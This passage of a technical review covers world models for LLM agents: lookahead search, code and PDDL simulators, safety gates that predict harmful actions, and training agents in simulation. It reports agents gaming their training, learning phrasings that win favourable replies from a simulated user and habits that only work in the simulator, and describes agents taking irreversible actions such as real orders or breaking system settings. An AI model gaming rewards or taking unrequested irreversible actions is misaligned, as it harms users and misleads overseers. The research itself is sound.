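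The browser's back button isn't a reliable way to return to an earlier page, because it may lose the scroll position or text that the agent has typed. The program instead resets the whole environment and repeats the actions that led to the page. If a page is $k$ actions into the task, trying $b$ candidates from it takes

$$1 + (b-1)(k+1)$$

actions, since every candidate after the first needs a reset and $k$ repeated actions. For five candidates on a page four actions in, that makes 21 actions and four resets, all to look one step ahead.

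This search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on all 910 VisualWebArena tasks, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. Koh and colleagues also tested different scorers on 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks. The agent solved 24.5% without search, 37.0% with GPT-4o as the scorer, and 43.5% with a scorer that was always right about whether the task was complete. Even with exact transitions and a perfect scorer, the agent failed more than half of the tasks. An exact simulator can't make up for poor candidate actions or a search that stops too early.

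An agent can't reset a live shop, so if it tries "Place order" while exploring, it places a real order. Replaying earlier steps also repeats their effects. If one of those steps adds a kettle to the cart, four replays add four more.

Koh and colleagues call actions like placing an order *destructive*, and suggest that a classifier or hand-written rules could keep the search away from them. That would make the search safer, but the agent could no longer look ahead at the actions it can't undo. They also suggest simulating with a world model. Tree search has also improved. *WebOperator* (2025), which adds what the paper calls safe backtracking, solved 54.6% of WebArena's tasks with GPT-4o. WebArena can be reset, though, so that score doesn't measure how often the agent would have placed an order or sent a message by mistake on a live site.

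### Does simulation prevent harmful actions?

Mei and colleagues justify world models on the grounds that many real actions are irreversible or hard to undo, which rules out trial and error. Avoiding real trial and error is the main advantage that researchers claim for simulation. Simulated search is harmless by design, but the claim that it makes the agent's final action less likely to be harmful needs evidence. As *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out, a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable, and a planner that picks the best predicted outcome will tend to favour actions whose outcomes the model overestimates.

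*World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WAC, an agent designed to avoid risky actions. WAC simulates each candidate action one step ahead, and a judge model rates the outcome and explains its rating. If no rating reaches a threshold, the action model uses those explanations to propose new actions. WebDreamer, by contrast, has to execute one of its candidates even if they all look bad.

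With Qwen3-VL-Plus, WAC solved more tasks than WebDreamer on both VisualWebArena (24.5% vs. 22.7%) and Online-Mind2Web (16.0% vs. 14.7%). Each gain is about four tasks, well within sampling error. On the 56 classified-ads tasks, WebDreamer solved one more task with the correction step than without it.

These experiments measure completed tasks but not harmful actions, so the only direct evidence that WAC avoids risk is a case study in which it corrects a bad first step. Its design also limits its use as a safeguard. The ratings measure progress on the task, so an order for the wrong kettle could rate highly because the task appears finished. If WAC reaches its limit on corrections without finding a good action, it executes the best one it considered.

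*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to rate the risk of an action directly. The model is given a list of safety policies and predicts the action's immediate effect, its longer-term consequences and any policies it would violate. If the risk is too high, the agent has to revise the action and, if necessary, its plan. In one example, an agent changes a computer's main Python version to get a project running. The change looks harmless but breaks other services that depend on the old version. Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks of unsafe computer use. These scores are for the whole system, including the written policies and revised plans, so they don't show how much prediction alone contributes.

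Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, come closer to isolating it. They gave four models office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks, with and without a gate that checks the predicted consequences of an action before allowing it. Each cell shows the result without prediction, then with the gate:

| Model | Safety score, digital | Completion score, digital | Safe successes, household |
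|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made all four models safer on the digital tasks, which is the best evidence here for the second claim. It used about six times as many tokens, and two of the models completed noticeably less of their work. On the household tasks, only Gemini improved. When the agents could read the predictions but were free to ignore them, safety on the digital tasks rose for two models and fell for the other two.

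Zhao and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the predictions and found that safety gains could persist. This is similar to the placebo notes in ALFWorld. Stopping an agent and asking for another action may help even when the stated reason is wrong.

A gate can also have high overall accuracy while missing many of the dangerous actions, because most actions are harmless. Imagine that 1% of an agent's proposed actions would do lasting harm and the gate catches 80% of those. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in 500 is

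$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.2)^{500} \approx 63\%$$

For orders and payments, asking the user to confirm is a simpler safeguard, and it doesn't depend on predicting anything.

### Handing the problem to a classical planner

A PDDL model has two parts. The domain file defines the types of action, and the problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. This is the Blocksworld rule for picking up a block, where `?b` stands for any block:

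```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (clear ?b) (on-table ?b) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (clear ?b))
               (not (on-table ?b)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

In RAP, a language model had to predict an action's effects every time the search tried that action. A classical planner only has to read the rule for those effects once, and can then apply it millions of times.

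*LLM+P* (2023) uses a language model only as a translator. The model translates a problem described in ordinary language into PDDL, the input language of many classical planners. A planner then finds a plan, and the model translates it back. On a set of robot planning problems, this method found optimal plans for most, while language models alone failed to find even a workable plan for most. Reasoning models have since closed much of that gap on small problems, as the Blocksworld results showed.

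A sound planner guarantees that its plan reaches the goal, and an optimal planner also guarantees that no other plan does better on the measure being minimized, such as the number of actions. Both guarantees hold within the PDDL model. They carry over to the world only if the rules are correct, the starting state leaves out nothing important, the actions have the effects described in the rules, and the goal is translated correctly. If a user wants the mug in the sink but the translated goal puts it beside the sink, the planner will return a valid plan for putting the mug beside the sink.

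The planner must also finish in time. Even with the exact rules, the strongest classical planner left many of Corrêa and colleagues' hard Blocksworld problems unsolved.

### World models written as code

A language model can also write the simulator as an ordinary program. Two systems from 2024 established the approach. WorldCoder writes Python code for an environment's transitions while exploring it, and GIF-MCTS works from recorded transitions. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), the paper that introduced GIF-MCTS, defines the target as a function that takes a state and an action and returns three things:

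$$(\hat{s}', \hat{r}, \hat{d}) = \texttt{step}(s, a)$$

GIF-MCTS uses Monte Carlo tree search to find a program that predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode is over. Each node is a complete program, and each branch is a prompt for the language model to write new code, improve the existing code or fix a bug.

Here is what the code for one household action, taking an object, might look like:

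```python
def can_take(state, obj, place):
    return (state["agent_at"] == place
            and state["location"][obj] == place
            and place not in state["closed"]
            and state["holding"] is None)

def take(state, obj, place):
    new = copy.deepcopy(state)
    new["location"][obj] = "hand"
    new["holding"] = obj
    return new
```

If the agent is at the desk and the mug is on the shelf, `can_take` returns `False`, so the planner rules out taking the mug. Once the agent walks to the shelf, the function returns `True`, and `take` produces a state with the mug in the agent's hand. Llama-3.1-8B usually failed this kind of check in the ALFWorld experiment.

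Now suppose that the language model had left out the line about closed places. The planner would take mugs out of closed cupboards in every plan where this seemed useful. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* counts a program as correct if it reproduces every recorded transition, but that test can miss such a bug. If a rule matters in a share $f$ of transitions, the chance that $m$ random recordings never test it is

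$$(1-f)^m$$

If a rule matters in one of every 1,000 transitions, there is a 61% chance that 500 recorded transitions will include no case of it, so testing against them would not reveal that a simulator gets the rule wrong. A planner may then run into the bug more often than it would come up in recordings, because an impossible shortcut makes a plan shorter.

Explicit simulators suit board games because the rules are complete and written down. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a language model the rules and some sample games and has it write a Python simulator for Monte Carlo tree search. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions such a simulator needs, including one that applies an action and one that lists the legal moves. Games with hidden cards need another function, which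 samples complete histories that fit what a player has seen. This separates guessing the hidden state from predicting what happens next, which a language model normally does together.

Players that search or train with an explicit simulator can outperform language models that play directly. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), tree search over a program written by a language model beat the same model playing directly by 29 games to 1 at Connect Four. The paper's model calls cost about $2 in total. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues report a similar gap in *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) for a game they invented. Agents trained in a simulator built from the written rules won about 79% of their games, and language models won about 11%. Both papers compare a player that searches or trains with one that does neither, so they don't show how much worse the search or training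 would have been if a language model had predicted the transitions.

### Code or language model, with the same planner

*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares an explicit simulator with a language model's direct predictions on four Atari games. A language model reads selected recordings and a file describing the game's objects, actions and layout, then writes the simulator as one runnable program. At each decision, a language-model planner sees a preview of what each action would lead to over the next 8 or 16 frames. The previews come from this program, from a language model's direct predictions or from the real game. A preview counts as correct only if the player's position matches the real game to the pixel.

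The table gives the average accuracy across five planner models and the total of their scores, with one run per planner:

| Game | Accuracy, language model | Accuracy, program | Score, language model | Score, program | Score, real previews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 5% | 27% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Assault | 7% | 91% | 147 | 315 | 126 |
| Alien | 2% | 34% | 47 | 48 | 81 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 22% | 19% | 25 | 25 | 30 |

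The program was far more accurate in Assault and somewhat more accurate in Skiing and Alien. The language model's slight lead in Montezuma's Revenge came mostly from actions that leave the player standing still, and it predicted none of the moves to the left or right correctly. But pixel positions are an especially hard test for a model that works in text. A rough description of a web page is also easier to use than a rough position in a platform game.

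Greater accuracy led to a clearly higher score only in Assault, and even there the real previews gave the lowest total of the three. Each planner had only one run, so luck must account for much of this. The planners may also have made poor use of the previews, like the agents that gained little from an exact simulator. The program is also limited because it always predicts the same outcome, so it can't represent enemies that move or reappear at random.

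In *TESS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used code to predict the effects of actions in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. They considered using a language model for each transition, but decided that the calls would take too much computation and that the model would sometimes invent outcomes. Opening a fridge has much the same effect as opening a cabinet, so each type of action needs only two functions, one for its preconditions and one for its effects. Writing all the functions took about 6,000 tokens for the whole experiment. A typical search took 55 steps, so predicting the transitions with a language model would have required tens of thousands of calls over the 1,000 test tasks.

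TESS still uses a language model for the parts that need general knowledge. The model turns the instruction into a list of conditions, picks places to look for missing objects, and removes pointless actions during the search. The search explores the partial plan with the lowest value of

$$f = \text{actions so far} + 3 \times \text{unmet conditions}$$

first. A plan with two actions and one unmet condition scores 5, so the search extends it before a plan with one action and two unmet conditions, which scores 7.

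With GPT-4.1 models, TESS completed 71.4% of the tasks that involved unfamiliar objects, compared with 47.8% for the next best prompted method. On unfamiliar types of task, it scored 74.7%, and the best competitor scored 75.0%. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, it scored 98.5%, compared with 91.8% for the next best method. The main comparisons don't include a language-model simulator in the same search, so the results support the whole system more than they support using code as the simulator.

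Xu and colleagues note that, with a reliable world model, search can in theory guarantee a correct and optimal plan. The faster search they use gives up part of that guarantee. It counts three actions for each condition, but sometimes a single action is enough, so it can overestimate the remaining work and return a longer plan than necessary. The language model may also remove an action that the plan needs.

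### Reading the real environment before predicting

Direct prediction has trouble with hidden data, and copying the environment may be impossible. A company's shared workspace, for example, can contain millions of records under different access rules. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which the simulator may read the real environment but never change it.

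If an agent is trying to cancel a flight booking, the simulator can look up the booking, then the fare rules that apply to it, before predicting the airline system's reply. It can do up to six such lookups for each prediction. If the reply is a long document with one changed line, the simulator can run a short Python program to make the change, which is safer than having the model reproduce the whole document.

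A simulator can use the result of each read to choose the next one. If every record points to one of $K$ possible next records and the answer is $D$ links away, a simulator that follows the links needs at most $D+1$ reads. A system that has to choose all its reads in advance may need close to $K^D$. With ten possibilities at each of three links, the simulator needs at most 4 reads, while the other system may need close to 1,000. This is a worst case, but choosing reads one at a time also helped in practice. On the hardest tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, GPT-5.4 solved 53.9% when it could choose its reads one at a time and 38.0% when it had to choose them all at the start. On the easiest tasks, the gap was only about five points.

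In the main experiment, the agent plays out 16 complete attempts at a task in simulation, the simulator's model scores them, and the program executes only the best one for real. The benchmarks are AppWorld, the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, and OfficeBench, which covers documents, spreadsheets and email. The table gives real success rates. The one-shot simulator predicts from a fixed prompt, and the last column uses a true copy of the environment:

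| Model and benchmark | One-shot prediction | With reads | With reads, four predictions combined | True copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, τ-bench | 22.6% | 78.7% | 89.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4, AppWorld | 13.3% | 65.3% | 77.8% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.4, OfficeBench | 16.3% | 52.7% | 59.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, τ-bench | 25.6% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, AppWorld | 14.0% | 45.3% | 69.4% | 81.4% |
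| Qwen3.5-35B, OfficeBench | 17.0% | 61.7% | 66.7% | 69.3% |

Reading first closed most of the gap in five of the six rows, and combining four predictions for each transition brought the success rate to between 83% and 98% of the true copy's. Li and colleagues also compared the method on Qwen with a version of Qwen trained as a world model. The trained version solved 28.5% of the AppWorld tasks and 54.0% of OfficeBench, so being able to look things up helped more than the extra training.

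The one-shot simulator does so badly partly because errors can build up. WebDreamer sees a real page after every click, but here the agent writes a whole sequence of actions in response to simulated replies, so one invented record early on can spoil the rest. The simulator's accuracy on each step therefore seems to matter. With Qwen, the simulator with reads predicted 82.2% of single observations correctly on OfficeBench but only 41.1% on AppWorld, where it fell furthest short of the true copy.

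The method needs an interface that lets the agent read without changing anything. The benchmarks provide one, but on an ordinary website reading can have side effects, such as marking a message as read when the agent opens it. Many sites still allow the most useful kind of read. Running a product search is harmless, so an agent could look up the real results, which helped greatly in WebShop, and use the language model to simulate only the purchase.

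### Plan length and known rules

A simple calculation shows why long plans favour explicit simulators. Say that a written model has a probability $q$ of being right about everything a plan depends on, and that a language model predicts each step correctly with probability $p$. If the language model's errors are independent, the written model is more reliable when

$$q > p^n, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{\ln q}{\ln p}$$

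where $n$ is the number of steps in the plan. With $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.99$, the written model is ahead from 11 steps onward. For a single step, the language model is ahead, at 99% compared with 90%. An agent that replans after every click only ever needs the short prediction.

This calculation applies only if someone can write the simulator. Li and colleagues make this the first test in their survey of text world models, recommending code where fixed rules describe the environment, as in games and software tools, and a language model where the outcome depends on broad knowledge of the world. For a warehouse, a puzzle or a company's own booking system, writing the rules down once is likely to be worth the effort, especially if the agent will run thousands of searches. PDDL is the better choice when an expert can check the rules and the user needs a guarantee, while code is more flexible when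 the state is complicated.

A resettable copy is best when the agent's owner also controls the software. Koh and colleagues mention programming and spreadsheets as good settings for searching with real actions, because the agent can undo them. A coding agent can run the tests on a copy of the project and see exactly what fails, so it has little reason to predict the result with a language model.

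On an unfamiliar website, where the agent doesn't know the rules and can't reset the server, a language model is often the only simulator available. The evidence supports relying on it for only about one step of lookahead. An agent can also combine these sources. On a shop's site, a few lines of code could add up the cart, a real search could supply the products, and a language model could predict what an unfamiliar button does. Li and colleagues describe combinations of code and language models as underexplored.

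## Is a world model worth more for training an agent than for planning?

In background planning, an agent practises inside a world model and later acts without simulating, so it uses computation for simulation during training rather than at each decision.

If a developer generates 8,000 practice attempts of 15 steps each, with one call to the agent and one to the world model per step, the total is 240,000 calls. A planner that makes 19 more calls per decision than a reactive agent makes that many extra calls in about 12,600 decisions, or some 2,500 tasks of five steps. For an agent with many users, practice soon takes less compute than planning, even including fine-tuning. But it requires access to the agent's weights. A planner can also work with a closed model, and Zhou and colleagues built Seer for agents that nobody retrains.

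### Copying imagined successes

Developers often improve an agent by letting it attempt tasks on real websites and fine-tuning it on the successful attempts. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WebEvolver*, found that the gains soon stop. With Llama-3.3-70B on 473 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites, the first round of fine-tuning raised the success rate from 33.0% to 38.7%, and two more rounds added nothing.

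Each round also produces a record of which page followed each action. Fang and colleagues used these records to fine-tune a second copy of Llama as a world model, so the agent and the world model improve in turn. The agent then retried its failed tasks inside the world model, for up to seven steps, and a copy of Llama that had not been fine-tuned selected the attempts that seemed to succeed. Adding these attempts to the real training data raised the agent's success rate to 42.5%, compared with 39.0% when the synthetic attempts were made without a world model.

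Two rounds of training raised the judged quality of the world model's one-step predictions from 35% to 73%, but quality dropped to 45% after three simulated steps. Much of the agent's practice therefore took place on pages unlike the real ones. Fang and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the agent needs to learn which action suits a page rather than what the site contains. In one example, the world model listed GitHub's sorting options correctly although its training data included no click on that menu.

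In *WebSynthesis*, Gao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used the simulated web to go back and try other actions, which a live site rarely allows. They ran Monte Carlo tree search with one Qwen2.5-7B model as the policy, another as the world model and GPT-4 as the scorer. The program stored each predicted page under its address, so that the same link always led to the same page. It took about 4,000 training examples from the finished trees, some showing direct routes to the goal and others showing wrong turns followed by a recovery.

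The resulting agent solved 14.9% of 134 WebArena tasks, compared with 11.2% for an agent trained on 7,400 real attempts. But only the first agent had also had a warm-up, with about 15,000 examples of describing pages, explaining buttons and predicting transitions. The paper includes the missing comparisons:

| Training attempts | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 11.2% | 14.9% |
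| Simulated | 9.7% | 14.9% |

With equal preparation, training on simulated attempts worked no better than training on real ones, although matching their results with about half as many examples is still useful. The paper also ranks its agent above GPT-4, but GPT-4's score of 13.6% includes map tasks that the other agents skipped. On the same 134 tasks, the paper's agent and GPT-4 each solved 20. In the conference version, Gao, Ye and colleagues (2026) report that agents trained only on simulated attempts beat agents trained on real ones on three benchmarks.

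### Reinforcement learning on imagined pages

Unlike fine-tuning, which copies successful attempts, reinforcement learning also uses failed ones. In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train NNetNav, an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B. Their world model is GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they fine-tuned to describe the changes on a page and then prompted to apply those changes. The agent starts from a page in a recorded attempt, often partway through a task, and acts for up to five simulated steps. A model then gives the simulated attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Half of the training attempts are real expert recordings.

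As in RLVR-World, training favours attempts with above-average rewards. To keep each update small, it compares how probable the new and old policies make everything the agent wrote in the attempt, $y$:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole attempt becomes about 7.3 times as likely, but $s$ is only 1.01. The exponent keeps small changes to each token in a long attempt from looking like one extreme change. The program also limits the effect of any $s$ that is too far from 1.

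These are average success rates over WebArena's five sites:

| Agent | Success |
|---|---|
| NNetNav, the starting point | 15.8% |
| DynaWeb with an untrained GPT-oss-120b as world model | 20.9% |
| Lookahead with a world model, no practice in it | 22.4% |
| WebRL, reinforcement learning from real attempts | 26.7% |
| DynaWeb | 31.0% |

DynaWeb lost about two-thirds of its gain when its world model was not trained on web transitions. The success rate on WebVoyager was 35.4% with that training and 28.6% without it.

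Practice worked best with simulations of four to five steps. The world model's predictions of small changes to a page were a 97% match. However, about 36% of actions lead to a largely new page, and the model got about 12% of those completely wrong, or roughly 4% of all transitions. If such errors are independent, a five-step simulation has a 20% chance of containing at least one, and a ten-step simulation has a 36% chance.

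*Qwen-AgentWorld* tested training an agent in simulated software tools and search engines. Training with ordinary simulation lowered a 35-billion-parameter agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, from 32.4% to 31.5%, and raised its score on MCPMark, a similar benchmark, only from 21.5% to 24.6%. The Qwen team then gave the simulator more information about the hidden state of each environment and instructed it to create difficulties such as failed requests and incomplete results. With these changes, training raised the agent's scores to 36.1% on Tool Decathlon and 33.8% on MCPMark.

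To train an agent to search, the simulator generated fictional worlds, so the agent couldn't answer from memory. This training raised the agent's score on WideSearch, a test of collecting facts from the real web, from 34.0 to 50.3. Training with a live search engine for the same number of steps raised it to 45.6.

The simulator was instructed not to reveal full answers in its search results. The agent trained with it learned to open more pages, rising from 2.5 per attempt to 4.0, while the agent trained with the live engine dropped to 1.5. So training with the simulator probably worked better because it was harder, rather than because the simulator was accurate. A developer could shorten a real engine's results in the same way, which would make the comparison fairer.

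### WebWorld, tested both ways

WebWorld, released by Xiao and colleagues in February 2026, offers the most direct comparison between using a world model for training and using it for planning. It was trained on 1.06 million trajectories, which are records of sequences of actions and pages. About 293,000 came from programs that clicked at random, 38,000 from agents exploring sites freely and 94,000 from agents carrying out tasks. Most of the rest are auxiliary data, including copies in other page formats and ordinary conversations. WebWorld predicts each page from the whole history, and its largest version scores roughly the same as Claude Opus 4.1 for correctness on WebWorld-Bench.

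To produce practice data, an agent receives a vague goal, such as booking a flight to somewhere, and acts on it inside WebWorld. A language model rewrites what happened as a specific task, which makes it likely that the task is possible in the simulated site. The agent attempts that task, and the program keeps only successes. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned two agents on 8,000 of these trajectories. MiniWob++ is a collection of small web exercises, such as filling in a form:

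| Agent | MiniWob++ | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4% → 59.3% | 9.8% → 20.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.9% → 63.2% | 15.1% → 24.3% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 64.3% | 26.6% |

The paper's standard errors give intervals of about 6 to 15 points for the smaller agent's gain on WebArena and 5 to 13 for the larger one's, so chance doesn't explain either gain. The results show that practice in WebWorld helps, but Xiao and colleagues don't compare these agents with ones trained on 8,000 real trajectories, so it's unclear whether it helps as much as practice on real sites.

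For planning, they used lookahead on MiniWob++. A *pointwise* scorer rates each predicted page separately, while a *pairwise* scorer compares two at a time. The full results are:

| World model | Scorer | Prediction format | Scoring | Search | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | Greedy action | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Page outline | Pointwise | Best of 3 | 63.8 |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o | Page outline | Pointwise | Best of 3 | 64.8 |
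| GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Page outline | Pairwise | Best of 3 | 64.5 |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o | Page outline | Pairwise | Best of 3 | 65.5 |
| WebWorld | GPT-5 | Page outline | Pairwise | Best of 3 | 67.5 |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o | Description | Pairwise | Best of 3 | 65.2 |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o | Description | Pairwise | Best of 5 | 65.9 |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o | Page outline | Pairwise | Best of 2 | 65.7 |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o | Page outline | Pairwise | MCTS | 65.4 |
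| WebWorld | GPT-4o | Page outline | Pairwise | Only when unsure | 65.5 |

With WebWorld as the simulator and GPT-4o as the scorer, pairwise scoring added only 0.7 points, though Xiao and colleagues describe its gains as substantial. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the scorer added 2.0 points, twice the gain from replacing GPT-5 with WebWorld as the simulator. Using GPT-4o in both roles did slightly worse than no simulation, in line with the other results on self-simulation.

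All of these differences are small. The standard error of the 64.3 is 1.9 points, so even the largest gain, 3.2 points, has an interval of roughly −2.1 to 8.5.

### Does training win?

Xiao and colleagues conclude that world models are more valuable for producing training data than for lookahead. On MiniWob++, training added 8 to 10 points and lookahead added at most about 3. But these gains came from different agents. Training helped Qwen models that started at 49% and 55%, while lookahead helped GPT-4o, which started at 64.3%. Even after training, the larger Qwen model scored below GPT-4o without lookahead. A weak agent makes many simple mistakes that practice can remove. Xiao and colleagues didn't report how much lookahead helped the same Qwen models.

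WebEvolver used a world model for both training and planning with the same agent, and planning helped more. On WebVoyager, training with simulated practice raised success from 38.7% to 42.5%, a gain of 3.8 points (interval −2.4 to 10.1). Adding two steps of lookahead raised it to 51.4%, a further gain of 8.9 points (interval 2.5 to 15.2). However, GPT-4o rated the simulated outcomes during planning, while training used only Llama, so some of the planning gain may come from GPT-4o's judgement. GPT-4o also judged whether the final attempts succeeded, which could favour actions it had chosen. On the 53 tasks from Mind2Web-Live, two-step lookahead solved only one more task.

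DynaWeb reports 31.0% for an agent trained with a world model and 22.4% for one that used a world model for lookahead. The paper describes the lookahead agent only as based on Llama-3.1-8B, so the two may not have started from the same fine-tuned agent. The trained agent also received expert recordings during its practice.

None of the three papers compares training and planning at equal compute. The evidence supports using a world model for training when the agent is weak and will do many similar tasks, mainly because each later decision then takes less compute. It doesn't establish that training improves decisions more than planning does, and WebEvolver's best WebVoyager result came from using the world model for both.

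### Teaching the agent to predict

Training can also build lookahead into the agent itself. Imagine-then-Plan trained an agent to decide how far to simulate but kept a separate world model. *Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removed the separate model. Before reasoning and acting at each step, its agent writes a short forecast of the rest of the task, some keywords it expects to come up, and its confidence of success.

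Fine-tuning alone on such forecasts didn't help a 2-billion-parameter model, which averaged 37.4% on seven sets of search questions, compared with 38.2% for the same model without forecasts. Zhang and colleagues call this the *format-capability gap*, because the model had learned to write plausible forecasts without becoming good at predicting.

They therefore started earlier, with a large body of recorded attempts used between general training and fine-tuning. A language model summarised what happened later in each attempt, and a program inserted the summary before an earlier action, so the agent had to learn to predict it. Fine-tuning then taught the format. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for correct answers, for keywords that really came up and for well-judged confidence. With $q$ as the stated confidence and $I$ as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the confidence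 reward is

$$R = I - (q - I)^2$$

An agent that states a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails. Its average score is highest when it states its true chance of success.

After reinforcement learning, the results were as follows. Implicit world modelling is an earlier way of adding world-model examples to an agent's training, and AIME is a mathematics competition:

| Training | Search questions | AIME, average | AIME, any of 30 attempts correct |
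|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 46.1% | 28.0% | 52.2% |
| Forecasts added only in later training | 47.0% | 28.0% | 51.1% |
| Implicit world modelling | 48.4% | 28.6% | 57.8% |
| All three stages | 50.6% | 29.5% | 60.0% |

The lead over implicit world modelling is 2.2 points on search and 0.9 on AIME's average, which covers only 90 problems. Writing the forecast seems to matter, since a model that had the early training but wrote no forecasts scored 45.2% on search, below the model without that training. But the experiment compares ways of training an agent and doesn't include a planner with an external simulator.

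*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports larger gains from an even simpler change. The Qwen team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict the next observation, with no tools and only one prediction at a time, then used it as an agent without further training. Its scores rose on all seven benchmarks, by between 3.4 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, and 12.8 points on WideSearch. Three of the benchmarks covered kinds of tasks that the prediction training did not include.

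On command-line tasks, the share of correct predictions in the agent's own reasoning rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, the agent correctly predicted that a mail server would reject an unknown recipient before checking the routing rules, and it fixed the right file. The earlier version of the agent expected the server to check the routing rules first, and it ran out of time.

The Qwen team treats this as direct evidence that better prediction caused the gains, but the comparison model had no equivalent reinforcement learning on another subject. Some of the improvement could come from more practice at careful reasoning. A comparison model with that training would help test this, especially since Che and colleagues' agents kept much of their gain after learning from the wrong transitions.

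### When practice rewards a mistake

Practice can teach an agent habits that work only in the simulator.

Suppose an agent can order a kettle in two ways. Choosing a delivery address first works 60% of the time, both in the simulator and on the real site. Pressing "Order" straight away works 90% of the time in the simulator but never on the real site. An agent that uses each method half the time succeeds in 75% of simulated attempts and 30% of real ones. Reinforcement learning in the simulator favours the second method, and once the agent uses only that method, it succeeds in 90% of simulated attempts and no real ones.

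Xiao and colleagues warn that WebWorld's bias toward favourable outcomes could interfere with training. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) found that seven leading models were markedly less accurate on operations that change the state, on which success often depends, than on operations that don't.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports an agent overfitting to a simulated user rather than a simulated website. When the simulated user's replies varied little, the agent earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner, than it did with a more varied user. But it then did worse when another model played the user, because it had learned phrasings that drew favourable replies from the model it trained with. Making the replies more varied reduced the problem.

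The robotics world model in *WoVR* (2026) could show a robot grasping an object when the real grasp failed. WoVR reduces such errors by starting simulations near the critical moment, so that fewer predictions come before it, and by updating the world model as the robot's policy changes. DynaWeb also shortens its simulations by starting them from the middle of recorded attempts, and WebEvolver retrains its world model on the agent's latest attempts.

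The Qwen team argues that its agents can't have been exploiting the simulator, because they improved on tests in real environments. Those tests show that the agents learned something useful overall, but the agents could also have learned bad habits that made the gains smaller.

### How much real experience is still needed

When trained only on simulated attempts, DynaWeb's agents did worse than agents trained with ordinary fine-tuning. They did much better when real recordings made up about 40% of the mix, and raising that share further added little.

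*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) reports that its system, DreamGym, matched standard reinforcement learning in real environments, although its agent practised only in simulation. But DreamGym's simulator starts with a store of real recordings, and WebSynthesis and WebWorld trained their simulators on real transitions. These systems still need real data, but they use it to build the simulator instead of training the agent on it directly. This saves effort if several agents can use the same simulator.

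*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) gives a rough exchange rate for a strategy game. A small model learned by copying successful games, some from the real game engine and some from inside a world model:

| Training games | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 imagined | 43.0 |
| 1,000 real | 47.5 |
| 2,000 imagined | 47.5 |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined | 53.5 |
| 2,000 real | 54.0 |

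By this measure, training on 2,000 imagined games helped as much as training on 1,000 real ones. But when added to real games, the imagined games helped nearly as much as the same number of extra real games.
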